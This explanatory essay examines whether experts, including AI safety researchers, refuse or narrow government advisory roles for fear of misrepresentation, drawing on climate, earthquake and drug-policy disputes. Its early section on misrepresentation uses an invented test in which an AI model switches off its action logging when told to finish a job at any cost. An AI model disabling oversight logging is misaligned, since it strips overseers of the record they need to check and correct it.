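# Willingness of AI experts to advise governments and the risk of misrepresentation

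## What do scientific advisers do, and how can their advice be misrepresented?

Governments ask scientists for advice on epidemics, drugs, climate change and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). The scientists supply evidence and judgement, while politicians make the decisions and often tell the public what the scientists said. In *Following the science?* (Colman, Wanat and colleagues, 2021), an interview study of COVID-19 pandemic advisers, a Dutch member of a government advisory board complained that the prime minister had claimed to do whatever the board said. The adviser called this "a very unpleasant comment" because it made the board responsible for what was really a political choice. The adviser said that the board only gave advice and that politicians should "not hide behind that advice".

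The prime minister had credited the scientists with a decision they had not taken, although nobody had falsified a finding. An expert who expects such treatment may conclude that advising is not worth the trouble. Do experts refuse, leave or narrow their advisory roles for this reason? Are AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, doing so now? The answers matter to governments because many countries lack the capacity to evaluate the most advanced AI systems independently, as a United Nations panel warned in July 2026 (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026).

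### The main advisory roles

An advisory role is any arrangement in which an expert gives evidence or judgement to a government or intergovernmental body. *Principles and Structures of Science Advice* (Gluckman, Quirion and colleagues, 2022) divides the work into evidence synthesis and brokerage, and most roles involve both. Evidence synthesis means establishing what researchers know and don't know about a question. Brokerage is an ongoing conversation in which the adviser helps officials frame their questions and understand the answers.

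A standing committee advises on one subject for years. The UK government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021) describes fairly well how one works: members sit as individuals, not as delegates of their employers, the committee gives its advice in writing and normally publishes it, and the report records serious disagreement. The European Union has a scientific panel of independent experts that supports enforcement of its AI Act.

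Governments also set up temporary panels that answer a particular question and then disband. The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which worked from 2023 to 2024, was one.

Government technical staff run tests and analyses themselves. In AI, they work at places such as the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. The UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010) protect independent advisers' freedom to speak in public, but they do not cover government employees, who answer to other codes of conduct.

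Two groups of experts write international assessments that review AI research for many governments at once: the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the more than 100 experts who write the International AI Safety Report. Tony Oweke used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such work is difficult because governments want assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible.

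A witness gives evidence to a legislature, usually in public and on the record. AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell have testified before US Senate committees.

The last kind of adviser is the informal briefer, who talks to a minister or an official by phone or in a meeting that may have no minutes. For AI, university researchers, non-profit groups and company staff all do this. Gluckman and colleagues describe informal advice as "often the most influential" kind.

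UK departments also borrow academics on secondment and keep "colleges of experts" on call, as the Institute for Government's *Government and academia* (2026) describes. The six roles differ in what an expert can do if a minister misstates their advice. A committee member or witness can point to a published text to show the error. An informal briefer can rely only on their memory of the conversation, which the minister may remember differently.

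### Six ways to misrepresent a finding

One invented test result can illustrate all six. A researcher sets an AI model to work in a simulated company network 100 times. In 50 runs the researcher gives it ordinary instructions, and in the other 50 tells it to finish the job whatever it takes. In 12 of the pressured runs and none of the ordinary ones, the model switches off the software that logs its actions. The researcher reports this, notes that the true rate under ordinary instructions could still be as high as about 6 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), and makes no recommendation about whether the government should allow the model on the market.

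People can disagree about this result without misrepresenting anyone. Under the UK government's code, a committee that offers a range of options should distinguish those that reflect different interpretations of the evidence, those that reflect uncertainty in it, and those that involve social, ethical or economic considerations. Officials can honestly disagree on any of these grounds. One may doubt that we can learn much about real offices from a simulation, another may think 50 runs are too few, and a third may accept every number and still want the model on sale for the sake of economic growth. None of them changes what the researcher reported. An official misrepresents the report, or its author, by claiming that it said something else.

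*Overstatement* means presenting a finding as stronger, more certain or more general than it was in the original paper. For example, a minister announces, "Scientists have proved that AI systems switch off their safeguards." The finding was about one model in one simulation, but the minister's claim is about AI systems in general. If the minister had said that 12 runs in 50 were alarming enough to justify a ban, that would have been a political judgement, which ministers are entitled to make.

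*Understatement* is the opposite, as in "Tests found no sign that the model evades oversight." State of the Planet (2019), a Columbia University blog, describes a real case in which the first Trump administration dismissed a US climate assessment as based on the most extreme scenario, although the assessment covered a variety of scenarios. This was a claim about the assessment's contents, which anyone could check, whereas arguing that the milder scenarios were more likely would have been a dispute about the evidence.

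Understatement can also come from bad arithmetic. Parkhurst (2016), in *Appeals to evidence for the resolution of wicked problems*, recounts a debate in Malawi over male circumcision to protect against HIV. Trials had found that circumcision cut men's risk of infection by around 60 per cent. A local politician objected that circumcised men therefore still had a 40 per cent chance of infection. But the trials had measured a relative reduction in risk. If 5 in 100 uncircumcised men caught the virus over some period, a 60 per cent cut would mean that 2 in 100 circumcised men caught it. The politician may have believed the 40 per cent figure, but it was a factual error that can't be defended as a difference of values.

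*Removal of conditions or uncertainty* is harder to judge, because every word that remains may be true. "The model switched off its logging in 12 of 100 runs" is correct, but it leaves out the simulation and the instruction to finish at any cost. Every summary omits something, so the fair test is whether the missing words would change what a listener concludes, as they plainly would here. Someone who thinks the instruction made no real difference can mention it and argue that, so the listener at least knows about it.

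With *implied endorsement*, a politician uses an expert's name or participation to suggest support for a decision the expert did not recommend. The statement itself may be accurate, as in "We approved this model after working closely with the scientist who tested it." A claim to be following a board's advice may also be accurate, but the Dutch adviser still objected to it. A minister could honestly say that they read the tests, weighed other factors and made the decision. Guidance on this point is unusually consistent. The British Academy's *Public trust in science-for-policymaking* (2024) warns officials against simply claiming to follow the science, and *Glossary of Terms* (Allen and Hernández-Mondragón, 2026) holds that advisers who gave reliable and transparent advice should not have to answer for the outcomes of policy.

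*Selective release* means publishing only the convenient part of the evidence. For example, the department publishes the 50 ordinary runs and withholds the 50 pressured ones. Some withholding is legitimate, and the UK government's principles allow it for reasons such as national security. A department that withholds the whole test has told the public nothing false about it, but publishing only half the runs misleads them about the results.

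Parkhurst distinguishes two kinds of bias, which helps with the borderline cases. Technical bias occurs when someone picks favourable results out of a larger body of evidence on the same question, or draws an invalid conclusion from them. Issue bias occurs when the choice of evidence steers a decision towards some concerns and away from others. A ministry that publishes studies of AI and jobs but never asks about loss of control shows issue bias. This is open to objection, especially if the ministry hides the choice behind talk of evidence, but the ministry has not changed any researcher's findings. In climate debates, people who accept climate change and people who doubt it have accused each other of technical bias, saying the other side chose start and end years to get the trend it wanted. Some who accept climate change made the same accusation about the Obama administration's emissions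 figures.

*Attacks on the expert's motives* fit the definition least well. The claim "This researcher makes a living by frightening people about AI" leaves the results of the 12 runs unchanged, but it belongs with the others because it presents a test result as the product of money or politics. Questions about money are fair, which is why UK committee members have to declare their funding and paid media work. But a critic who raises the funder's interests is arguing about the test only if they show how those interests shaped the instructions given to the model.

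None of the six requires bad faith, and trackers of political interference can mislead on this point. *Attacks on Science Tracker* (Barbati-Dajches, Ellickson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US campaign group, sorts news reports of such interference. The method usefully records altered results, restricted data and censorship as separate types, but it treats anything an elected or politically appointed official does as politically motivated. That may be a sensible rule for coding news stories, but it cannot distinguish a lie from a misread percentage, and the difference may matter a great deal to an adviser deciding whether to stay.

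### What an expert can do about it

Advisers can always say nothing in public. Many of the pandemic advisers Colman and colleagues interviewed were reluctant to criticise governments that departed from their advice, and some said politicians had asked them not to comment. Advisers can also complain privately. In the UK, they complain to the department's chief scientific adviser, who should take the complaint to the Government Chief Scientific Adviser if it is especially serious or the department cannot resolve it.

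The first open step is a public correction, in which the expert states what the finding was and was not. This is fairly ordinary. Advisory bodies mostly stay out of arguments over policy and speak up only "when the advice is misinterpreted", according to a 2015 OECD report that Piotrowski covered for the news site SciDev.Net. The rules are less clear. The UK government's principles allow advisers to communicate their advice publicly even when it appears to conflict with policy, but its code bars committee members who speak to the media in a personal capacity from commenting on the committee's outputs. The chair usually speaks for the committee, so if a minister misstates its report, a member may have to persuade the chair to correct the error.

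A further step is cautious wording, where the expert keeps advising but makes narrower claims with more conditions, so that a politician has less to exaggerate. From the outside this looks like good scientific practice, and often it is. According to The National, Maria Ressa, co-chair of the UN scientific panel, told reporters that the panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding. Nothing in that account suggests that fear of misrepresentation was the reason.

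An expert can also limit their role by staying available on narrower terms. They might answer only factual questions, answer only in writing, or help on condition that nobody mentions it.

The far end is withdrawal, an expert's own choice to refuse an advisory role or resign from one.

The scale is ordered roughly by how far the expert steps back, not by harm. When an expert resigns, the government loses one adviser and everyone knows about it. But if an expert quietly weakens a warning, ministers may never learn that a stronger one was justified.

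### Withdrawal, dismissal and silent refusal

Dismissal is not withdrawal. The UK Home Office sacked David Nutt as head of its drugs advisory council, a controversy that later prompted a consultation on the rules for such committees, according to Research Professional News' *Government updates guidance for science advisory committees* (2011). Nutt did not choose to go, so the sacking itself is no evidence that experts are unwilling to serve. (If colleagues resign in protest at a dismissal, they have withdrawn, and the reason is the dismissal.)

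Other departures are easier to misread. Sometimes the government side ends the role. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Future directions for scientific advice in Europe* describes how Jean-Claude Juncker, as president of the European Commission, chose not to renew the post of chief scientific adviser, which Anne Glover had held for three years. Members of UK committees cannot assume they will be reappointed, so a name missing from a list may mean only that a term ended. Other people leave for a better job elsewhere. A simple count of vacant posts would not distinguish between these reasons.

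Existing tallies record what governments do, so they do not show how often experts decline to advise them. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Silencing Science Tracker Revamped Amid Trump Administration’s Attacks on Science* (2026) counts over 700 US government attacks on science since November 2016. Barbati-Dajches and colleagues use eleven types of attack, including changes to advisory committees and lost positions, but none covers an expert's decision to turn down a role.

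An expert's decision not to advise a government is hard to observe because it usually leaves no trace. An official calls a researcher, the researcher says they are too busy, and the official calls someone else. Or a qualified person does not apply for a publicly advertised committee vacancy. Officials may also stop asking people they expect to say no, so there is no refusal to find.

Research on censorship in science has the same problem. *Measuring Censorship is Difficult. Stopping it May Be Harder* (2023), a commentary by researchers who co-wrote a journal paper on the subject, describes the task as capturing studies nobody published and statements nobody made. Censorship researchers can at least test whether findings that lean a certain way are missing from the published record, because statistics gives them some idea of what a complete record would look like. No one has a comparable estimate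 of who would have advised a government if nothing had put them off. Departments do not reliably count even the people who agree to advise. The Institute for Government found that any evaluation UK departments carry out tends to be informal, and urged them to collect basic figures such as the number of secondments.

Even when an expert is known to have refused to advise a government, the reason may be unclear. A Council of Europe brief on self-censorship among academics lists four broad motives: fear of consequences, a belief that speaking out would change nothing, a wish to protect other people or a cause, and personal gain, which includes avoiding extra work. An expert with any of these motives could send the same polite refusal. Interviews can uncover motives, but studies that recruit serving advisers, as Colman and colleagues did, reach people who agreed to advise. Resignations announced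 in a public letter are much easier to find than refusals, but they come from the people most willing to protest publicly.

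## Why would a scientist refuse, limit or keep an advisory role?

Experts who turn a government down seldom publish their reasons. But after Donald Trump won the 2016 US presidential election, many lawyers, academics and former officials argued in print about whether decent people should work for the new administration. *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark, 2021) reviews their arguments and then looks at what federal officials actually did. The essays mostly advised lawyers and government staff, who have more to lose by leaving than outside scientific advisers do, because they give up a salary while an adviser usually still has a university job. Otherwise, much the same considerations apply to scientific advisers.

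### Arguments for leaving and for staying

The most obvious risk of advising a government is to one's reputation. Eliot Cohen, a former State Department official, at first encouraged conservatives to join the administration but to keep a signed, undated resignation letter in their desk. Five days later Cohen withdrew the advice, warning that anyone who served would risk their integrity and probably end up making excuses for other people's conduct. Scientists face a similar risk because, if a minister exaggerates a finding, the colleagues who review the researcher's papers and grant applications may assume that the researcher exaggerated it.

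Some people also fear sharing responsibility for harm. Clark discusses the legal philosopher David Luban's idea of a "desk perpetrator", an official who sets wrongdoing in motion by drafting and signing papers. An adviser signs no orders but may still feel answerable if a minister bases a decision on their test result, even if the adviser would have decided differently. The commentator Benjamin Wittes thought that accepting a political appointment was an act of affiliation but taking a career job was not. A seat on a scientific committee is more like the career job, unless ministers announce decisions in the committee's name.

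Retaliation can come from outside government. In 1995 the climate scientist Ben Santer was lead author of a chapter in a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The chapter attributed global warming to human activity, and industry "absolutely vilified" Santer, according to Neil Harris, an ozone chemist interviewed for the study *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013). Harris thought the attacks had made later IPCC authors much more careful about what they wrote. Advisers occasionally face legal danger too, as when Italian prosecutors charged scientists with manslaughter after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake.

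An expert may also have better uses for the time that advising takes. A lawyer who had worked in the Justice Department's civil rights division under George W. Bush warned that pursuing justice there under Trump could prove futile, and recommended working for advocacy groups and legal aid offices instead. Some officials seem to make such a move. *Quitting in Protest, but to Where?*, a conference paper from April 2026, used LinkedIn data to track federal employees who left around changes of president. Those who cared about policy went disproportionately to non-profit organisations, where they kept trying to influence it. It is therefore hard to separate withdrawing from government from leaving for a better job, because the new job was better partly in that it gave these people a better position from which to argue for policy.

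On the other side, the lawyer Susan Hennessey argued that reasonable experts had a duty to serve if asked, and that staying out to protect one's integrity would not make the world safer. Other writers thought nobody was obliged to serve, but that an insider could soften bad policies. Luban calls such a person a "desk mitigator" and points out that the role is only possible where the workplace leaves some room to object. For a scientific adviser, that room may mostly mean seeing drafts. As an adviser, the researcher in the invented test described earlier could strike out "AI systems switch off their safeguards" and write in "one model, in a simulation" before the minister spoke, while someone outside the department could only send a correction afterwards.

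People also stay because they fear that someone less careful might replace them, or that no one would. Persuasion's *Don't Quit, You Wavering Bureaucrat* urges US officials never to leave their posts, and cites a warning from Oskar Eustis, a leader of a coalition of non-profit theatres, that departures from one agency could make that agency easier to abolish. Wittes made a more tactical case for waiting, arguing that resigning over a particular illegal order does more to turn the public against that order than resigning in anticipation of abuses.

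The arguments for staying are harder to check than the arguments for leaving. An adviser can tell when a minister has misquoted them but can rarely tell whether their presence prevented a worse decision, and they have an interest in believing that it did.

### When a threat to leave carries weight

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it by complaining (voice). Loyalty is an attachment that inclines them to complain before they leave. For an adviser, exit means refusing or resigning, and voice ranges from a private word with an official to a public correction.

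Officials can find it harder to dismiss a complaint from an adviser who might leave. But if leaving is very easy, the people who would have complained most leave early and the complaints stop. Outside advisers can leave very easily, so a government may lose its sharpest critics before it has heard much from them.

A threat to resign works only if the minister believes it and would be worse off if the adviser left. The minister is more likely to believe an adviser who has another job and has said in advance what sort of misuse would make them resign. Officials soon discount an adviser who keeps objecting but never leaves. Hirschman thought this had happened in Lyndon Johnson's administration, where officials who doubted the Vietnam War became known as the in-house dissenters and their colleagues could predict their objections and ignore them.

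Even a believable threat to resign fails if the minister would be glad to see the adviser go. Hirschman saw that some organisations welcome their critics' departure because life is quieter without them. Advisers have more leverage as a group, because a minister can usually replace one committee member without much fuss but would struggle to explain why every member left in the same week. Clark counts more than a hundred Trump administration officials who resigned on principle, many of them together, and finds that joint action had the most effect when powerful officials threatened to resign as a group.

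Many people resign without trying to force a change in policy. In the letters and articles that Clark examined, officials wrote of wanting to avoid taking part in something, to distance themselves from it, or to acknowledge that staying on was futile. A person who resigns to avoid taking part has succeeded on the day they leave, even if the policy goes ahead unchanged.

Hirschman also described how officials can become trapped in their roles. Unlike a customer who stops buying a bad car, an official who resigns over a dangerous policy still has to live with the results. The more dangerous the policy becomes, the more strongly the official feels that they must stay to prevent the worst. They may be right, but the same reasoning would keep them from resigning however dangerous the policy became.

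### A simple model of the choice

Hirschman did not write down how these costs and benefits fit together. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (2017) recasts the framework as a formal model of what most political situations have in common. A much cruder model will do here, purely as an illustration and with made-up numbers. Suppose that an expert accepts an advisory role if

aB > mL + C

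where *a* is the chance that the government uses the advice properly, *B* is the value the expert places on that, *m* is the chance that somebody misrepresents the advice, *L* is the expert's loss if that happens, and *C* is the cost in time. If the government simply ignores the advice, the expert loses only the time.

Suppose a = 0.3, B = 10, C = 1 and L = 8. The expected benefit, aB, is 3, and subtracting C for the expert's time leaves 2. The expected loss from misrepresentation is 8m, so the expert refuses when m is above 0.25. In general, the limit on m is (aB − C)/L. A right of public reply that halved L to 4 would raise the limit to 0.5, so the expert would accept twice the risk of misrepresentation even though the government was no more honest than before.

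The limit also depends on whether anyone listens. If *a* fell from 0.3 to 0.2, the expert would refuse once *m* passed 0.125. At *a* = 0.1, the expected benefit would only offset the time spent, and the expert would refuse even a government that never misrepresented anyone. This is the futility that some of Clark's officials wrote about. Such an expert might still mention a misquotation in their resignation letter, and a reader could easily mistake it for the cause.

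In this model, an expert might also limit a role rather than refuse it outright. Suppose m is 0.4. The full role now has an expected loss of 4.2 (0.4 × 8, plus 1) and an expected benefit of 3, so the expert refuses it. They might still help anonymously. Anonymity could cut L from 8 to 2, and perhaps B from 10 to 7, since an anonymous warning counts for less. The expected benefit is then 2.1 and the expected loss 1.8, so the expert accepts. An official whose advisers ask to stay anonymous may be dealing with people who would otherwise have refused.

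The formula has no term for duty. Adding a duty worth 2 to the left-hand side would raise the original limit from 0.25 to 0.5, as much as the right of reply did. But people who feel a duty don't always treat it as a quantity to add up. Hennessey's expert serves because someone asked. Other people will not lend their name to a policy they find repugnant, however useful their advice might be, so no value of B is large enough for them.

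In the model, each expert decides alone, but members of a real committee watch one another. When one resigns, the others may seem to approve of whatever caused the resignation, which raises L for everyone who stays. A joint threat to resign could instead lower m. If it made a minister careful enough to bring m down from 0.4 to 0.2, the experts with L = 8 would again find the role worth taking, and nobody would have to resign.

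The model also compares advising with the government getting no advice at all, but if an expert refuses, the government will probably ask somebody else. An expert whose replacement would be just as good adds very little by accepting and can decline with a clear conscience. Refusing does more harm than the formula shows if the replacement would mislead the minister.

Finally, experts have to guess m. Those who have never advised a government will probably rely on other people's experiences, and they tend to hear about the bad ones. A single notorious dispute could put researchers off advising many governments that had nothing to do with it.

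### Who is left on the panel

Christopher Williams, an education researcher at the University of Birmingham, complained in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that UK civil servants were telling researchers to hold back reports until after a general election. Williams predicted that bodies that abuse the integrity of research will eventually fail to attract the best researchers, and suggested a "slow boycott" of government work. Williams gave no figures, but the model gives a reason the prediction might come true.

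At m = 0.4, experts with L = 8 refuse, as above. Experts with L = 2 accept, because their benefit of 3 exceeds their cost of 1.8. If L mostly reflects how much a person minds seeing their findings distorted, the panel loses the members who care most about accuracy. The panel need not shrink, because the government can fill the empty seats with more people whose L is 2. With the other numbers unchanged, those people would accept at any value of m below 1. They also have less reason to object when a minister misstates their work, so the minister may do it more often.

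There are good reasons to doubt parts of this argument. L reflects how much a scientist has to lose as well as how much they care about accuracy. A young researcher on a short contract can lose far more from a public row than a professor with a permanent post, though both may care equally about getting the facts right. The professor's L may even be low because they are willing to contradict a minister on the radio, which would make them an excellent panel member.

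People who care about accuracy may also care more about seeing good advice used. If the expert with L = 8 has a B of 16 instead of 10, the expected benefit rises to 4.8, which exceeds the downside of 4.2, so that expert stays at m = 0.4. The panel loses its most conscientious members only if conscientiousness increases the pain of being misrepresented much more than it increases the satisfaction of being heard, and it isn't obvious that it does.

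*Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) finds a different pattern using a more careful model, built for US civil servants. A president and an official each put effort into devising a policy, the president chooses which one to adopt, and the official then either helps carry it out or quits. The policy goes ahead in both cases. An official who cares about policy gets "clean hands" by quitting, meaning they avoid taking part in something they detest, but they give up any influence over what comes later. An election follows, and the process repeats.

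In this model, a range of moderates are the most likely to quit. Officials with extreme views who oppose the president may put up with a bad term in the hope of shaping policy under a friendlier successor. Some very moderate officials stay under a broadly friendly president whose policies go too far because they may be able to tone down the next president's. As hostile presidents of each party follow one another, the agency is left with extremists and "slackers", who care only about their pay.

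If advisory panels worked the same way, some of the people who remained would care a great deal, but more about winning the policy argument than about accuracy. The comparison is loose, however, because a committee member on a fixed term has less chance than a career official to wait for a new government. The evidence on officials also doesn't quite fit the model. The studies that Cameron and de Figueiredo cite found that departures after a change of party rose most at the highest levels and among people whose views were furthest from the new president's.

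### Understating the findings instead

An expert can also keep the role but make weaker claims. Suppose the expert with L = 8 softens the wording of a report, which lowers m from 0.4 to 0.2 and B from 10 to 9. The expected benefit of 2.7 then slightly exceeds the downside of 2.6, so the expert agrees to serve.

Brysse and colleagues think that climate scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, so their errors tend to be underestimates. They call this "erring on the side of least drama." Their study gathered comparisons of IPCC projections with later events and found more underestimates than overestimates. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. IPCC projections also left out the greenhouse gases that melting permafrost could release. The overestimates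 included temperature forecasts in the first IPCC report.

Scientists may fear being attacked for a warning that does not come true, as NASA was over Arctic ozone. In January 1992 its researchers found unusually high levels of an ozone-destroying form of chlorine over the Arctic, and in February the agency warned the public that a major ozone hole could open there that spring. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected, the necessary clouds did not form, and no hole appeared. A *Washington Times* editorial accused NASA of crying wolf for ideological reasons, and a scientist at another US government agency implied that the work was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said afterwards that the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Following that rule would reduce false alarms but also delay some true warnings.

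Interviews gave better evidence of motive. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that for many IPCC scenarios the scientists' own best guesses were worse than the figures in the report. Harris agreed that each IPCC report had underplayed the more extreme possibilities. These are the opinions of only two ozone specialists, but they describe a gap between what experts believed and what they signed, which comparing forecasts with outcomes could not reveal.

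The researchers suspect that the tendency is stronger in groups. Before the IPCC's 2007 report, new observations had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than computer models predicted. The scientists who wrote the sea-level chapter could have used the models with a warning, offered several rough estimates, or presented their figure as a probable minimum. Instead, they left out any future acceleration of the ice flow, noted that they had done so, and published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres of sea-level rise by 2100. Soon afterwards, some individual scientists gave estimates as high as two metres. Several of the IPCC authors told the interviewers that they had made the best judgement possible with the information they had. That is a good defence, but an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether the judgement was sound or timid.

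Brysse and colleagues do not think fear of attack is the main cause of scientists' caution. The IPCC draws on scientists from all over the world, including countries where climate researchers faced little hostility, and the pattern is older than some of the best-known attacks. They found the same distaste for drama in the debate over whether a meteorite killed the dinosaurs, in which no industry had a stake. Statistical convention also encourages caution, since researchers usually take more care to avoid false positives than false negatives. On this account, political pressure makes scientists who already favour caution more cautious. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues (2019) give a similarly mixed explanation for what they call the "remarkably conservative" tone of the IPCC's language about probability, citing the panel's own guidance, the complexity of the research and exposure to politically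 motivated debate. Neither study shows how much less cautious scientists would be if they trusted politicians to quote them fairly.

Researchers also disagree about how much scientists understated climate change. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* reports a comparison of a 1996 IPCC projection with about 30 years of satellite measurements. The IPCC projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres, and the sea rose by 9. The projection underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so other errors must have partly offset this. The comparison therefore supports Brysse and colleagues on the ice sheets but not on total sea-level rise. The climate researcher Alexis Berg, reviewing a newspaper article for the fact-checking site Science Feedback, rejected the idea that the field had completely underestimated climate change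 and said its projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

A newer objection concerns the short summaries that politicians and journalists tend to rely on. In *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026) used language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from all six IPCC assessments and ten large US and UK news outlets. They found that the summaries for policymakers lean towards the more severe end of the technical evidence, and that press coverage leans further in that direction. Both the summaries and the coverage stay within the scientific ranges the IPCC accepts, and the shift comes mainly from stressing the larger effects within a range. In *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, Pielke explains that the models scored each pair from −2 to +2 for severity, so the published results are averages over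 many small differences of emphasis.

Galiani and colleagues and Brysse and colleagues can both be right, because the first group compared texts with other texts and the second compared forecasts with the real climate. Cautious scientists may set a technical range too low, and the summary may still stress the top of that range. The IPCC's lead authors write the summary together with its member governments, so a scientist who softened a chapter for fear of exaggeration would only partly control which of the chapter's numbers reached the public.

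## What did scientists do in past disputes with the governments they advised?

Public disputes between scientists and governments produce letters, investigations and sometimes court judgments, whereas a scientist who softens a report usually leaves no evidence of it. Eight disputes since 2004 left enough of a record to compare what provoked the scientists (from a badly placed paragraph to a manslaughter trial), how many of them left, and whether the government found replacements.

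### The drilling moratorium of 2010

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, and BP's well began leaking oil. President Obama asked the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, for a report on how to make offshore drilling safer. Salazar's counsellor Steve Black ran the project. Seven experts suggested by a member of the National Academy of Engineering volunteered to review the report's 22 safety recommendations. The Interior Department later acknowledged that nobody had asked the experts to review a ban on drilling.

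The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Federal Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling* (2010) reconstructs what happened next from emails and interviews. Salazar had decided to recommend a six-month moratorium and wanted the summary at the front of the report to stress that experts had reviewed the work. At 11.38 pm on 26 May, Black emailed a draft summary to the White House. The draft had the moratorium on the first page and the statement about expert review on the second, directly after the safety recommendations that the experts had seen. At 2.13 am a White House staff member sent back two edited versions, both with the statement about expert review directly after the moratorium. Black read the edited summary and saw nothing wrong with it, and the department published it later that day.

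A reader would naturally have concluded that seven engineers had endorsed stopping work on 33 wells. Black told investigators that "recommendations" had always meant the ones in the body of the report. Each sentence could therefore be defended separately, but the order of the sentences implied an endorsement that the engineers had not given. The rushed editing that produced this order took only a few hours.

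One of the reviewers, from the University of California, first heard about the moratorium two days later, when Senator Mary Landrieu asked him about it. Another, an engineer, called Black to complain and wrote to the governor of Louisiana and two US senators that the reviewers had not agreed to the report's main recommendation. Several colleagues also signed the letter. The reviewers also disagreed with the policy itself. At a later hearing, a member of the US House of Representatives quoted them as writing that "a blanket moratorium is not the answer".

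The department apologised in writing on 3 June, a week after publication. It said plainly that the reviewers had not been asked about the moratorium, but defended the decision. Salazar apologised again in a conference call and at a meeting in Washington. Investigators later interviewed three of the reviewers. By then the engineer considered the affair a "non-issue", and a second reviewer accepted that it had been an editing mistake. The Californian said he didn't really know whether it was a mistake, but preferred to assume that people meant well.

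Nobody resigned, but the review was over, so there was little to resign from. The engineer and the Californian were still trying to persuade the department to adopt a narrower moratorium, even though the government had misused their names. This is more informative than the lack of resignations. The quick apology probably helped, but so did their wish to influence an important decision that was still open.

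The apology did not settle the matter in Congress, where House Republicans went on investigating for more than two years. Mary Kendall, the acting inspector general, told Salazar in a covering memo, *Report of Investigation* (Kendall, 2010), that the summary could have been clearer but that the department had not definitively broken the law on the quality of government information. A department spokeswoman repeated that it had not meant to mislead anyone (*Interior Department report on oil drilling moratorium misleading*, Los Angeles Times, 2010). In a report, the House Natural Resources Committee argued that Kendall's interest in getting the job permanently appeared to have compromised her independence. Politicians who opposed the moratorium also quoted the reviewers, who had originally objected to other politicians using their names to support it.

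### L'Aquila, 2009 to 2015

Early in 2009 a series of small earthquakes unsettled the people of L'Aquila, in central Italy. Geologists dismissed a local amateur's claim to have evidence that a large one was coming. On 30 March the tremors jumped to magnitude 4.1. Physics World reports that the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department called a meeting of the Major Risks Commission, the government's expert panel on natural hazards, for the next day.

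In a television interview before the meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said the scientific community had assured him there was no danger, because the tremors were releasing energy. Seismologists do not accept that the energy released by a swarm of small tremors makes a large earthquake unlikely. Six days after the meeting, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people and displaced 65,000, according to ANSA's *Earthquake scientists acquitted in L'Aquila ruling* (2014).

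Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter. According to Eos, they argued that the seven had contributed to 29 of the deaths by assessing the risk inadequately and falsely reassuring the city. In October 2012 a court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison.

Mackinnon (2014) reports that an Italian court had found the scientists guilty of negligently downplaying the risk of an earthquake. Many people outside Italy came to believe they had been tried for failing to predict it, and Mackinnon's own report opens by describing the case that way. The difference matters to potential advisers because nobody can predict earthquakes, so a law that punished failure to do so would make it reckless to serve on any such panel. A law against careless reassurance would deter advisers much less, at least if they trust the courts to distinguish it from honest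 uncertainty.

The commission's members evidently did not trust them to do so. The day after the verdict and prison sentences, its president, the physicist Luciano Maiani, who had not been on trial, resigned along with at least two other senior figures. He said that the commission could not work calmly or give the state disinterested advice in such conditions. The television interview had taken place three and a half years earlier, which suggests that they resigned over the threat of prosecution rather than an official's misuse of science.

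In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists. It upheld part of the case against De Bernardinis but cut his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals on 20 November 2015, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court* by INGV, the national geophysics institute, where some of the defendants had worked. It also let De Bernardinis's conviction stand, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015). The courts thus cleared the scientists but not the official who had spoken to the public. This took more than six years from the earthquake, and for two of those years the scientists had convictions and prison sentences under appeal. In Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, Giulio Selvaggi, one of the six, said there was "nothing to celebrate" because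 the people of L'Aquila were still in pain.

The commission continued after the resignations and still advises the Italian government. An expert considering joining it today could rely on the final judgment, but would also know how long the others had waited for it.

### David Nutt and the UK drugs council

David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, chaired the UK's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which recommends how strictly the law should treat each drug. In February 2009 the home secretary, Jacqui Smith, forced Nutt to apologise for comparing the risks of taking ecstasy with those of riding a horse. That July Nutt gave a lecture in London that criticised the government for treating alcohol and tobacco separately from illegal drugs. Nutt had discussed the lecture with the Home Office beforehand, according to *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal* (Corbyn, 2009). After an edited version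 became public, Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed Nutt on 30 October.

Johnson wrote that Nutt could not be "both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy". Nutt answered that a committee was not independent if a home secretary could sack its members at will.

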